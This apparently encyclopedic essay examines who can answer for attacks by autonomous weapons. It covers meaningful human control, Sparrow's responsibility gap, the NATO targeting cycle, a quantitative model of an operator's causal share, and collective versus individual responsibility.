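# Collective responsibility and meaningful human control of autonomous weapons

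## Autonomous weapons, human control and the kinds of responsibility

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States, lawyers and philosophers widely hold that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control" and that a human being must answer for what the weapons do. They disagree about who that person is. Engineers design the weapon, officials test and approve it, a commander decides to use it and operators supervise it, so if it kills the wrong people, many people have contributed to those deaths. Some writers think one of these contributors, usually the commander, can answer for the attack. Others think the contributors can answer for it only together, or that the military unit or the state must answer as a body, and some doubt that anyone can answer for it.

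### Weapons and loops

A weapon is autonomous if it collects information through sensors, matches this against target characteristics that people defined beforehand, and then attacks. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), its operator may therefore not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. An autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a human operator on the ground makes every decision to fire.

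Diplomats have needed a more exact wording. They have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), drafted by a group of governmental experts, provisionally characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This includes systems for which a human has set the target's parameters. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that the test is what a system can do, regardless of the purpose for which engineers designed it. The chair said that a system falls under the characterisation if personnel name only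 a class of targets and the system selects which objects in that class to attack, and contrasted this with personnel picking out a particular enemy formation themselves.

Commentators describe the human role in an attack by its place in the "loop", the cycle from finding a target to striking it. A human is *in the loop* when he or she must approve each attack. Crews of the Predator, the drone from which US forces fired missiles in Afghanistan, choose the target and release the weapon, so the Predator is not an autonomous weapon by the definition above. A human is *on the loop* when the system attacks by itself but somebody can override it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies have carried on ships since the 1970s, works this way against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for anyone to approve each burst of fire. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene after activation.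 The Israeli Harpy NG can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, searching for enemy radars and attacking those it finds without an operator's involvement.

These labels describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself. The South Korean sentry gun Super aEgis II, for example, can reportedly run in a fully autonomous mode, which implies that it has other modes. The labels are also a poor guide to the quality of human control. A supervisor with three seconds to object is formally on the loop, but it is questionable how much control that veto provides.

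### Meaningful human control

Doubts of this kind motivate calls for "meaningful human control", which means human control over a weapon that is sufficient, in quality and not only in form, for lawful use and for human responsibility. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) credits the phrase's place in the debate to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. From April 2013, Article 36 published a series of papers arguing that international law should require such control over each individual attack. Governments that disliked the idea of a ban took an interest. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute this interest to the phrase's simplicity, its "constructive ambiguity", and the chance to avoid an intractable dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. The drawback of the ambiguity was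 that delegations could endorse the requirement while meaning quite different things by it.

One early attempt to supply the content came from Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, who wrote a briefing paper for treaty delegates in 2016. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable that a machine should apply force with no human control at all. And a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the sign, with no real grasp of the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From there they arrive at four elements:

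- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes apply these elements to each individual attack. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that a human must exercise legal judgment over each attack, at the tactical level, so a general's order for a whole campaign is not enough. They concede that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends and the next begins. If a weapon struck widely scattered objects of the same type, it would be harder to treat the strikes as a single attack, and the commander would know less about what was happening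 around each target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini ask what human control is for. They find three functions, each of which answers a standard objection to autonomous weapons. First, control must guard against failure, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians. They are thinking of image-recognition systems, which make strange errors that a person would easily catch. Second, control must provide a basis for accountability, so that the legal conditions for attributing responsibility are met when a weapon breaks international law. Third, it must preserve human moral agency, because a moral agent, and never an artefact, should take decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of people, including combatants.

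Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that how much control these functions require depends on the mission, the place and the weapon. They adapt a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. On the first step, a human selects the target and initiates the attack. On the second, a program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them. On the third, the program selects the target and a human must approve it. On the fourth, the program attacks unless a human vetoes it, and on the fifth, it attacks based on the mission that someone defined at activation. They would make the first two steps the default and let states agree on exceptions. A veto might be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, while features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as loitering, learning and swarming, would require more human control. The scale measures how much of the work falls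 to humans but not how many humans share it, although the accountability function depends on that number.

States have since moved closer on wording than on substance. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair later told a preparatory committee, according to a United Nations transcript. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the references to control and human judgment as setting new legal standards or requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in November the treaty's Review Conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding one.

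The civil society coalition Stop Killer Robots had told the same experts in March, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), that responsibility and accountability are possible only where there is meaningful human control. This claim is stronger than it may look, because it implies that once control lapses, no amount of legal drafting will make anyone a fitting person to blame. The best-known argument for that conclusion predates the phrase "meaningful human control".

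### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no technical fault or confused order. The machine had reasons, though none that could justify the act. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may have intended to frighten other troops who were watching. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the machine does it.

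The question matters to Sparrow because he thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can bear responsibility for each death. He argues that killing people when no one takes responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. The rules of war will also restrain nobody unless there is someone to follow them and someone for courts to try. Sparrow accepts that no one is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes it typically impossible to find a responsible individual.

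Sparrow considers the programmers first. If they were negligent, they are responsible. But if they warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway take on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

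The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, and armed forces prefer this answer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that the comparison would hold if autonomy meant only unpredictability, but he thinks it also means that the weapon chooses its own targets, so the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. Blaming the officer for those choices therefore becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

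That leaves the machine, and Sparrow's objection to holding it responsible is about punishment. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting object of blame and therefore of punishment, and punishment involves suffering. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would punish it unless it suffered in a way that moved us as human suffering does. A machine that suffered in this way would be a moral person. Its owners would then have as much reason to grieve over its destruction as over a soldier's death, which would defeat the point of sending machines to war.

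Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them but do not understand their actions well enough to deserve punishment. He thinks autonomous weapons will probably remain in a similar position for the foreseeable future. An army that uses them must either hold no one responsible for some deaths or blame an officer who could not have prevented them. Both are unjust, so he concludes that using the weapons would be unethical.

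Keeping a human in the loop would help for a time, he says. But combat is speeding up, enemies can jam the link between operator and weapon, and a state that requires human approval will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. Part of the problem also remains even with human approval. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon that a computer has marked as hostile relies on the computer's classification and may have no time to check it.

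Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, reduce the core of the argument to two premises: self-learning autonomous systems cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do, and in some situations no human can justly bear it either. Harm can therefore occur for which nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already called this a *responsibility gap*, meaning that someone ought to bear responsibility for the harm but nobody fittingly can.

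Most of the controversy concerns the second premise, which Sparrow defends with a demanding idea of autonomy. He describes machines that form and revise something like beliefs and values of their own, and he admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" do otherwise must remain somewhat mysterious. He accepted that the weapons that existed when he wrote were analogous to other long-range weapons that may go astray. On his terms, the officer is probably still responsible when a Harpy hits a radar next to a hospital. Kneer and Christen report that later authors have attributed the responsibility gap to the opacity or complexity of algorithms, which does not require a machine with a will. This makes the argument more applicable to real weapons, but it also reopens the comparison with artillery.

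### What "responsible" can mean

So far the word "responsible" has had several meanings, and people are often responsible in one sense but not in another. Kneer and Christen give the example of a driver whose car loses a wheel. She drives carefully, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. She is *causally* responsible for the damage, since her driving was among its causes, but she is not *morally* responsible, because blame requires some control over one's actions and their consequences.

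Suppose now that she was driving a delivery van for a firm. It may be reasonable for the firm to require her to write a report, explain herself to a manager and stay off the road until the inquiry ends, even if she did nothing wrong. This is *institutional* responsibility, which comes with a role. *Legal* responsibility follows its own rules. A court might acquit her of any offence and still order the firm to compensate the owner of a crushed fence.

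The same distinctions apply to a military strike. An operator's keystroke may help cause a death for which the operator deserves no blame. An officer may have to account for the strike to a board of inquiry. A superior may face trial under *command responsibility* for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, and the state may owe reparation under the law of *state responsibility* for its forces' wrongful acts. *Accountability* means being open to blame, sanction or a demand for explanation, before the law or within an institution. Sparrow's argument concerns moral and legal responsibility; he does not doubt that one can trace the causes of the bombing. An army therefore cannot refute him simply by naming an officer who will sign for the weapon, because the signature establishes who is accountable, but not whether blaming that officer would be just.

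Responsibility can also be divided by time. *Retrospective* responsibility is answerability for what has already happened, and *prospective* responsibility is a duty to see to something in future. Kneer and Christen adopt a list of four responsibility gaps from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. Three concern the past: nobody may be culpable for a harm, nobody may be able to trace and explain how it came about, and citizens may get no explanation from a public agency. The fourth is a gap in "active" responsibility, which opens when the people who design, use or work with a system are not aware, capable or motivated enough to meet their obligations towards it.

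Prospective and retrospective responsibility often go together, since we commonly blame people for harm that they had a duty to prevent. But an officer can fulfil that duty by testing the weapon, studying the terrain and restricting the search area, and the weapon can still kill civilians. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply to Sparrow that even in such cases someone could be responsible by consent, because a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, a kind of "blank check". Their reply depends on whether consent can make blame fitting or only makes someone available to receive it.

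### Many hands

Sparrow's gap arises because a machine comes between people and the outcome. Another difficulty, which philosophers call the *problem of many hands*, would exist without any machine. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it can be hard to find one who is responsible for it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini list operators, commanders, developers, manufacturers and procurement officials as possible defendants after an unlawful attack with an autonomous weapon. They expect each to point to their own limited role or to the complexity of the system, and each of these excuses may be honest. Roff and Moyes observe that we like to picture a single person judging and acting, but in reality different people contribute at different points. Some maintain the weapon, and others produce the information about the place where someone else will use it. Roff and Moyes want all of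 them to be identifiable afterwards. The experts' draft of March 2026, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), likewise referred to a "chain of human command and control". Such a chain includes many people, and the phrase does not specify which of them is responsible for the result.

The two difficulties are easy to confuse because an autonomous weapon usually raises both, but each can occur without the other. If one person built, launched and supervised a learning weapon alone, Sparrow's argument would apply in full, but there would be no problem of many hands. That problem would arise without any autonomy if a large staff sent an ordinary guided missile into the wrong building because of an outdated file. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because adding another supervisor may improve control over the machine while making it harder to say whose decision the attack was.

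If no single person can answer for an outcome, perhaps several people can. *Collective responsibility* is the general term for this, and it covers two ideas that an example helps to separate. Four removal workers carry a piano down a staircase. One takes the corner a little fast, another has left a strap loose, and the piano slips and breaks a neighbour's leg. None of them could have carried it alone, each relied on the other three, and neither mistake would have done the damage without the other. It seems natural to say that the four are together responsible for what they did. This is *joint responsibility*, which the individuals bear without there being any additional agent.

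But the removal firm may be responsible too. Its office sent four people to a job that needed five, after years of complaints about short-handed crews. The firm has procedures for making decisions and can change them, and it can apologise and pay compensation even if all four workers and the manager have since left. *Group-agent responsibility* is the responsibility that an organised group bears as an agent in its own right. In war, the firm's counterpart would be a military unit, an armed force or a state. The comparison with the staircase is imperfect in one way that matters for joint responsibility. The workers could see each other and worked on one task at the same time, while the engineer who trained a weapon's targeting software and the officer who launches it may act years apart and never meet.

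Whether any of this can fill a responsibility gap depends on how the gap is defined. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines it as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that we intuitively think we should allocate and the amount that we can attribute to "any person or collection of persons". Under that definition Sparrow's argument is incomplete, because he considers the programmers, the officer and the machine only one at a time. He does not ask whether the people among them, along with the operators and the officials who approved the weapon, might be responsible for an attack together even if none of them can be held responsible alone. It may be that they cannot be, or that an individual was to blame all along and talk of the group only helps that person avoid blame.

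## The argument that control requires collective responsibility

Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly answer for some attacks by autonomous weapons. Another argument accepts much of his case against blaming individuals, but holds that a group can answer where they cannot. Its premises are:

1. A weapon is under meaningful human control only if some human agent can fittingly answer for its attacks.
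2. In some realistic uses, no individual has the control and knowledge needed to answer for the outcome.
3. In those uses, a collective has them.

Therefore, in those uses, meaningful human control depends on collective responsibility.

This argument is reconstructed from the work of philosophers, engineers and students of military practice, some of whom would reject its conclusion. If we kept premises 1 and 2 but held that only individuals can answer for anything, the weapon would be out of control and, as Sparrow concludes, nobody should use it. To avoid this result, the argument needs two unstated assumptions: that the "human agent" in premise 1 can be a group, and that we can fittingly blame a group that has enough control and knowledge. Critics of premise 2 reply that a commander or some other individual can answer for what the weapon does, and critics of premise 3 reply that a group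 cannot fill the responsibility gap.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most detailed support for premise 1. It starts from a theory of personal responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help and still be unable to leave the house, so the process behind that failure does not respond to reasons. Someone who acts under brainwashing responds to reasons, but those reasons are another person's.

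Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act. A weapon can then be under human control even if nobody approves individual attacks, provided it meets two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons bear. It depends on how the system would behave if circumstances were different. If children were at the target, the system would detect them, and if the commander's reasons for attacking changed as a result, its behaviour would change too. Good results do not show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did so very well, but only by detecting snow, which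 was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A weapon that recognised armoured vehicles by something that tends to accompany them might likewise pass every test on the range and still fail the tracking condition.

The tracking condition requires a weapon to track human reasons but does not specify whose. They may be a designer's, a legislator's or a policy-maker's, even if the operator disagrees. The condition does not favour individuals over groups, so a weapon could track rules that a committee agreed on but that none of its members would have written alone.

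*Tracing* concerns the people behind the system. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we blame him because his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. For an autonomous system, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that "at least one human agent" among those who design, program, operate or deploy it understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

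This wording allows several people to be responsible, but at least one of them must meet both requirements, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later add that he or she must meet them "at the same time". They illustrate this with programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because they lack training or experience with it. Between them, the programmers and commanders have everything that tracing requires, but no one person has all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap and conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

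So the original condition does favour individuals. If we read premise 1 this way, the argument fails, because once premise 2 rules out every individual, the weapon is out of control whatever a collective knows. A later restatement weakens this preference only a little. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) holds that "human persons and institutions" should remain in control of self-driving cars and responsible for them. But its tracing condition still refers to persons ("at least one, ideally more").

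The individual wording makes sense because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to prevent harm as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards, and prevention requires people who are able and motivated to act. The commander in their example has no reason to hold the weapon back, and the programmers do not think that doing so is their job. For a group to satisfy the condition, its members would therefore need both the right knowledge between them and a working way to combine it before an attack. Otherwise the programmers and commanders would count as being in control, although none of them was in a position to stop the harm.

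Even with such an amendment, premise 1 concerns answerability and does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They argue that she is culpable because the weapon is under her control.

### Who controls what in a targeting process

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how armed forces actually decide to attack. Merel Ekelhof, a lawyer who studies military decision-making, attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that the debate concentrates too much on the weapon and the moment of attack. In NATO doctrine, targeting is a cycle of six phases that follows political guidance. The phases can overlap, and information moves in both directions between them.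 In simplified form, the cycle runs as follows:

| Stage | Who decides | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Political guidance | The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body | Whether to intervene, the aims, the restrictions and broad sets of permitted targets |
| 1. Objectives | The joint force commander, with the commanders of the component forces | Concrete military tasks and limits on collateral damage |
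| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff and targeting specialists | A prioritised list of targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists | Which means, and how many, suit each target |
| 4. Decision and assignment | The commander | Which force attacks which target |
| 5. Planning and execution | The assigned unit and its operators | Route, timing, final checks and release |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts | How much damage the attack did and whether to recommend another |

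Target selection therefore begins before the first phase and continues through several others, although many people think of it as something that a weapon or its operator does. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, though armed forces often describe intelligence work as mere support. For this reason she prefers to discuss "autonomous targeting" rather than autonomous weapons. Software that helps compile the target list may affect who dies more than the software in the missile does.

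Suppose a unit launches a weapon that circles over a valley and attacks air-defence vehicles. It hits a lorry full of farm workers. The intelligence staff knew that lorries use the valley road at harvest time, but not that the weapon sometimes mistakes lorries for its targets. The engineers knew about these mistakes but had never heard of the valley. The commander used summaries from both groups to set the search area and hours, but neither summary mentioned lorries. The operator launched the weapon as ordered. Although they all had some control over the outcome, none of them knew enough to foresee it.

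Timing makes this kind of division hard to avoid. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that identifies 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack. The paper concludes that there is no single moral decision maker. It distinguishes *prior* control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from *real-time* control, exercised while the problem is happening. People who decide early have time to deliberate but know less about the situation in which the weapon will attack, while those who decide late know more but may have only seconds.

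One person also probably could not absorb everything that matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether the staff could switch the weapon off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well the operators are trained.

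But a division of labour does not by itself establish premise 2. The targeting process also exists to bring information to people who can decide, and the joint force commander is responsible for executing the campaign. A commander does not need to know everything the staff know. It may be enough to know when to refuse or ask for a smaller search area. Roorda (2015) relies on this point in *NATO's Targeting Process*, arguing that states may lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow steps like NATO's and humans make the critical decisions about when and how to employ the weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that we cannot assume commanders will be able to assess all these variables just because a procedure requires it. Both may be right about different cases, since Roorda describes what a good process makes possible and the reply concerns what happens if the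 people in it lack the necessary training.

The number of realistic uses that fit premise 2 is also debatable. Sari (2026) notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous targeting mainly against objects such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. In those uses an individual may well know enough. Sari expects advances in sensors and machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and environments. Some of this expansion may already be happening. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used loitering munitions that attack without human approval in the final stage of flight. She also warns that focusing on the human at the end of the process draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing data.

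### Measuring an operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, mathematically test the natural assumption that an operator who has the last word controls the outcome. They measure how much of what a combined system does is due to the human and how much to the machine. Their measure covers only *causal* responsibility, but they suggest that human control is not meaningful if the human's causal share is negligible.

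The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome, entropy is 0 if we already know the answer and 1 if both answers are equally likely. The general formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible outcome x. For an operator who sees a machine's classification of an object and then decides whether to attack, the human share is

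**Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

where Z is the outcome (attack or no attack) and Y is the machine's classification (target or non-target). H(Z) is our uncertainty about the outcome at the start, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know how the machine classified the object. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the human share is 0. If the outcome has no connection with the machine's classification, the share is 1.

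For an example, we can take most of the values from Douer and Meyer. One in five objects is a real target, and getting a non-target right is worth two thirds as much as getting a target right. The operator and the machine agree on these values but observe different properties of the object. The operator knows how reliable the machine is and makes the best possible use of both sources. "Sensitivity" measures how well each of them can tell targets from non-targets, with 0 meaning not at all. Let the machine's sensitivity be 2 and the operator's 1. For 1,000 objects, their equations then give these results:

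- The machine classifies 193 objects as targets, and is wrong about 54 of them.
- The operator attacks 178 of those 193 objects, and 7 of the 807 that the machine classified as non-targets.
- The operator therefore attacks 185 of the 1,000 objects, which gives H(Z) = 0.691 bits.
- The remaining uncertainty is 0.401 bits if the machine's answer was "target" and 0.071 bits if it was "non-target". The weighted average is H(Z | Y) = 0.193 × 0.401 + 0.807 × 0.071 = 0.135 bits.
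- The human share is 0.135 / 0.691, or about 0.195.

This operator can overrule the machine every time, but accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in what the system does. The operator attacks about 44 of the 54 objects that the machine wrongly classified as targets. The model assumes a perfectly rational operator, who defers to the machine because it is the better observer, not out of laziness. Douer and Meyer find that the human share generally drops below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human. If we ignore time pressure, the share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading.

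These numbers make the model's support for premise 2 look stronger than it is. An operator who ignored the machine and decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 1 but would hardly have meaningful control. A careful operator who agreed with a nearly perfect machine would have a share close to 0, despite a real opportunity to prevent each attack. The share is also an average over many decisions, whereas blame usually concerns one of them. The model contains only one human and one machine, so it does not divide the machine's share among the engineers and officials who shaped the machine. A low share for the operator is therefore no evidence that a collective is in control.

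Douer and Meyer mention an older model by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that does cover groups. It sets a person's share of an outcome at 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to what the others did, that would have made this person's choice decisive. If three officers all approve a strike that needs all three approvals, each officer's choice is decisive, so N is 0 and each has a share of 1. If the strike needs only one approval, the other two would have had to refuse before the third officer's choice could matter, so N is 2 and each has a share of 1/3.

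This is awkward for premise 2. Armed forces often give several people the power to stop an attack, and on this model each person in such a chain can be fully responsible in the causal sense, not just slightly responsible as one might expect. These people had the power to prevent the outcome, so if they cannot answer for it as individuals, it must be because they lack knowledge. The premise is therefore strongest for cases like that of the valley, where several people could have stopped the attack but none had sufficient reason to.

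### What the collective would need to have

Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. If no individual had enough control and knowledge, a collective may have had enough, but it is also possible that no collective did.

*What is meaningful human control anyway*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes a strike in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful control. The article draws attention to the weapon's developers and designers, and to the campaign planner who authorised its use in that environment and allowed it to strike in remote areas. Together, they could know and do far more than the operator, but they do not yet form a collective that could have prevented the deaths. In the valley case, the engineers' test results and the staff's knowledge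 of the harvest would have been useless if they had stayed in separate offices.

A collective needs some connection between its members. If the contributors know that they are working on the same operation and can pass on warnings, we can reasonably say that they could have prevented the deaths together, which would be a basis for joint responsibility. Alternatively, the armed force may have procedures that gather information and change how its members act, which would be a basis for group-agent responsibility. For example, an operator sees the results of a few launches at most, but in the assessment phase of targeting, analysts who compare the results of two hundred launches may discover that the weapon attacks a lorry in one launch in twenty. The force can then withdraw the weapon.

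However, if the analysts' report reaches a general who can withdraw the weapon, the general has both the knowledge and the control, so an individual can answer for later attacks. If the report reaches nobody who can act on it, it is questionable whether the force had the relevant knowledge either. Premise 3 is most plausible between these extremes, where the information is too extensive for one person to judge or the power to act on it is divided. Suppose that only the manufacturer can correct the software, only the staff can keep the weapon away from roads, and attacks will remain unsafe unless both are done. No individual can then make the weapon safe, but the manufacturer and the staff can do it together.

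### How strong a conclusion the premises support

The claim that control "depends on" collective responsibility can mean that collective responsibility is part of what control means, that control needs it in practice for some uses, or that it is useful for control but not necessary.

Some writers come close to the claim about meaning. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe meaningful human control as something that emerges from the interactions of several people and technology over time. An essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, written by a co-author of early briefing papers on the concept, similarly describes human control as the set of structures that people create to manage the conduct of war. But procedures and structures are not agents, so we cannot blame them. Control without a collective is also easy to imagine. If one person built a simple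 autonomous weapon, understood it thoroughly and launched it at an abandoned ship on an empty sea, they would have meaningful control over it and could alone answer for the result.

Premise 1 therefore cannot show that control always involves collective responsibility. It ties control to some kind of responsibility and, if we amend the tracing condition, allows a group to bear it. Simply defining the term more broadly would help little, given the complaint in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

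The claim that some uses need collective responsibility in practice depends on all three premises, and most heavily on premise 2. Its defenders must identify particular uses in which no briefing, training or restriction would put one person in a position to answer for the use. In the valley, one sentence about lorries in the commander's summary might have been enough. Where such a remedy is available, control does not strictly require collective responsibility, although collective responsibility may be the best way to ensure that somebody applies the remedy.

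This last possibility concerns prospective responsibility, which the case of the programmers and commanders supports more clearly than it supports shared blame. If they had all accepted a duty to find out what the others knew, at least one of them could have met the original tracing condition and answered for the attack individually. The group's prospective responsibility would have made individual responsibility possible. Showing that the group must also answer afterwards would require a case in which its members fulfilled that duty as well as anyone could expect and still no individual could answer for the attack.

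The claim that collective responsibility is useful needs only a weaker form of premise 3, that groups often notice and prevent what their members would miss on their own. It does not require premise 2, so even someone who thinks the commander always answers for an attack can accept it. For the same reason, it does not show that a weapon is out of control when only the commander answers for it.

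## The case that individual responsibility is enough

Somebody decides to send autonomous weapons to war. Wood (2024) starts from this point in a short reply to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, whose paper, announced for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022), assesses the claim that groups can be responsible where no individual can. Wood argues that, despite the hype about "autonomous" weapons, one or more humans will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for everything that follows from it. He thinks philosophers should discuss responsibility with a clear view of how wars and armed forces work.

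If Wood is right, premise 2 of the argument for collective responsibility is false in nearly every real case, and there is no responsibility gap for a collective to fill. His view allows several people to be responsible for an attack, as long as each answers for his or her own decisions.

### From taking a risk to answering for it

Sparrow's objection to blaming the commanding officer was that the officer's orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses. Individualists can reply that the officer knows this when ordering the launch. Their reasoning runs as follows:

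1. The person who launches an autonomous weapon knows, or ought to know, that it may attack something that nobody intended it to attack.
2. That person can refuse to launch it, or can limit where, when and against what it operates.
3. Anyone who knowingly exposes others to an avoidable risk must answer for the harm if it comes about.

Therefore, the person who launches the weapon must answer for what it does, even if nobody could have predicted the particular attack.

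A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day cannot predict which way the fire will spread. That does not excuse her if the fire destroys a neighbour's barn, because its unpredictability is what made it risky to light. Similarly, a weapon's unpredictability may be a reason to demand more of the people who launch it.

The second premise is harder to accept for weapons that nobody can recall after launch, but Wood (2026) defends it even for these. He argues that people can control them by setting limits before launch and by tying each deployment to a distinct human decision. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72 °F (22 °C). It adjusts the heating without further instructions, but he still controls the temperature. He then imagines a smarter thermostat that senses how warm he feels and learns from his habits. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it lets the room cool, although a colleague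 who may fall ill in the cold is coming to a meeting. The thermostat does not respond to his moral reason for keeping the room warm, so it fails the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Wood insists that he still controls it, even if he can change the setting only early in the morning, and that he has failed his colleague, perhaps because he is forgetful. He calls such systems "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading".

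The example works because Wood could have thought of his colleague. If the thermostat had a broken sensor he could not have known about, we would hesitate to say he had failed anyone. The title of Taylor's answer to Wood's 2024 reply, *Responsibility for What?*, is a good question to ask about the third premise. If "must answer" means having to explain and justify oneself, the premise is plausible for anyone who exposes others to a risk. If it means deserving blame, the premise holds only when the risk was unjustified or the person was careless. We do not blame surgeons for every patient who dies, for example, although they knowingly take risks with their patients' lives.

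### Only persons can be guilty

Individualists also have an older argument against collective responsibility in general. The Welsh philosopher H. D. Lewis called the idea barbarous in 1948, writing that nobody can be responsible, in the properly ethical sense, for what another person does. Jan Narveson, a Canadian philosopher, later argued that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility, because only individuals are moral agents. Guilt requires a mind that can understand a wrong and choose it or fail to avoid it, and an army has no mind besides those of its members. Blaming the army therefore means blaming either nobody or all its members, including those who objected or knew nothing. The judges at Nuremberg made a similar point in 1946: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

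This argument limits guilt to persons, but it does not guarantee that anyone is guilty. Sparrow could accept all of it, since if no person meets the conditions for guilt, nobody is guilty. Lewis's conditions make this outcome more likely, because he held that people are morally guilty only for conduct they themselves considered wrong. That would clear a careful officer, but also a careless official who never thought about the danger. To show that individual responsibility is enough, individualists need an account of blame that includes negligence.

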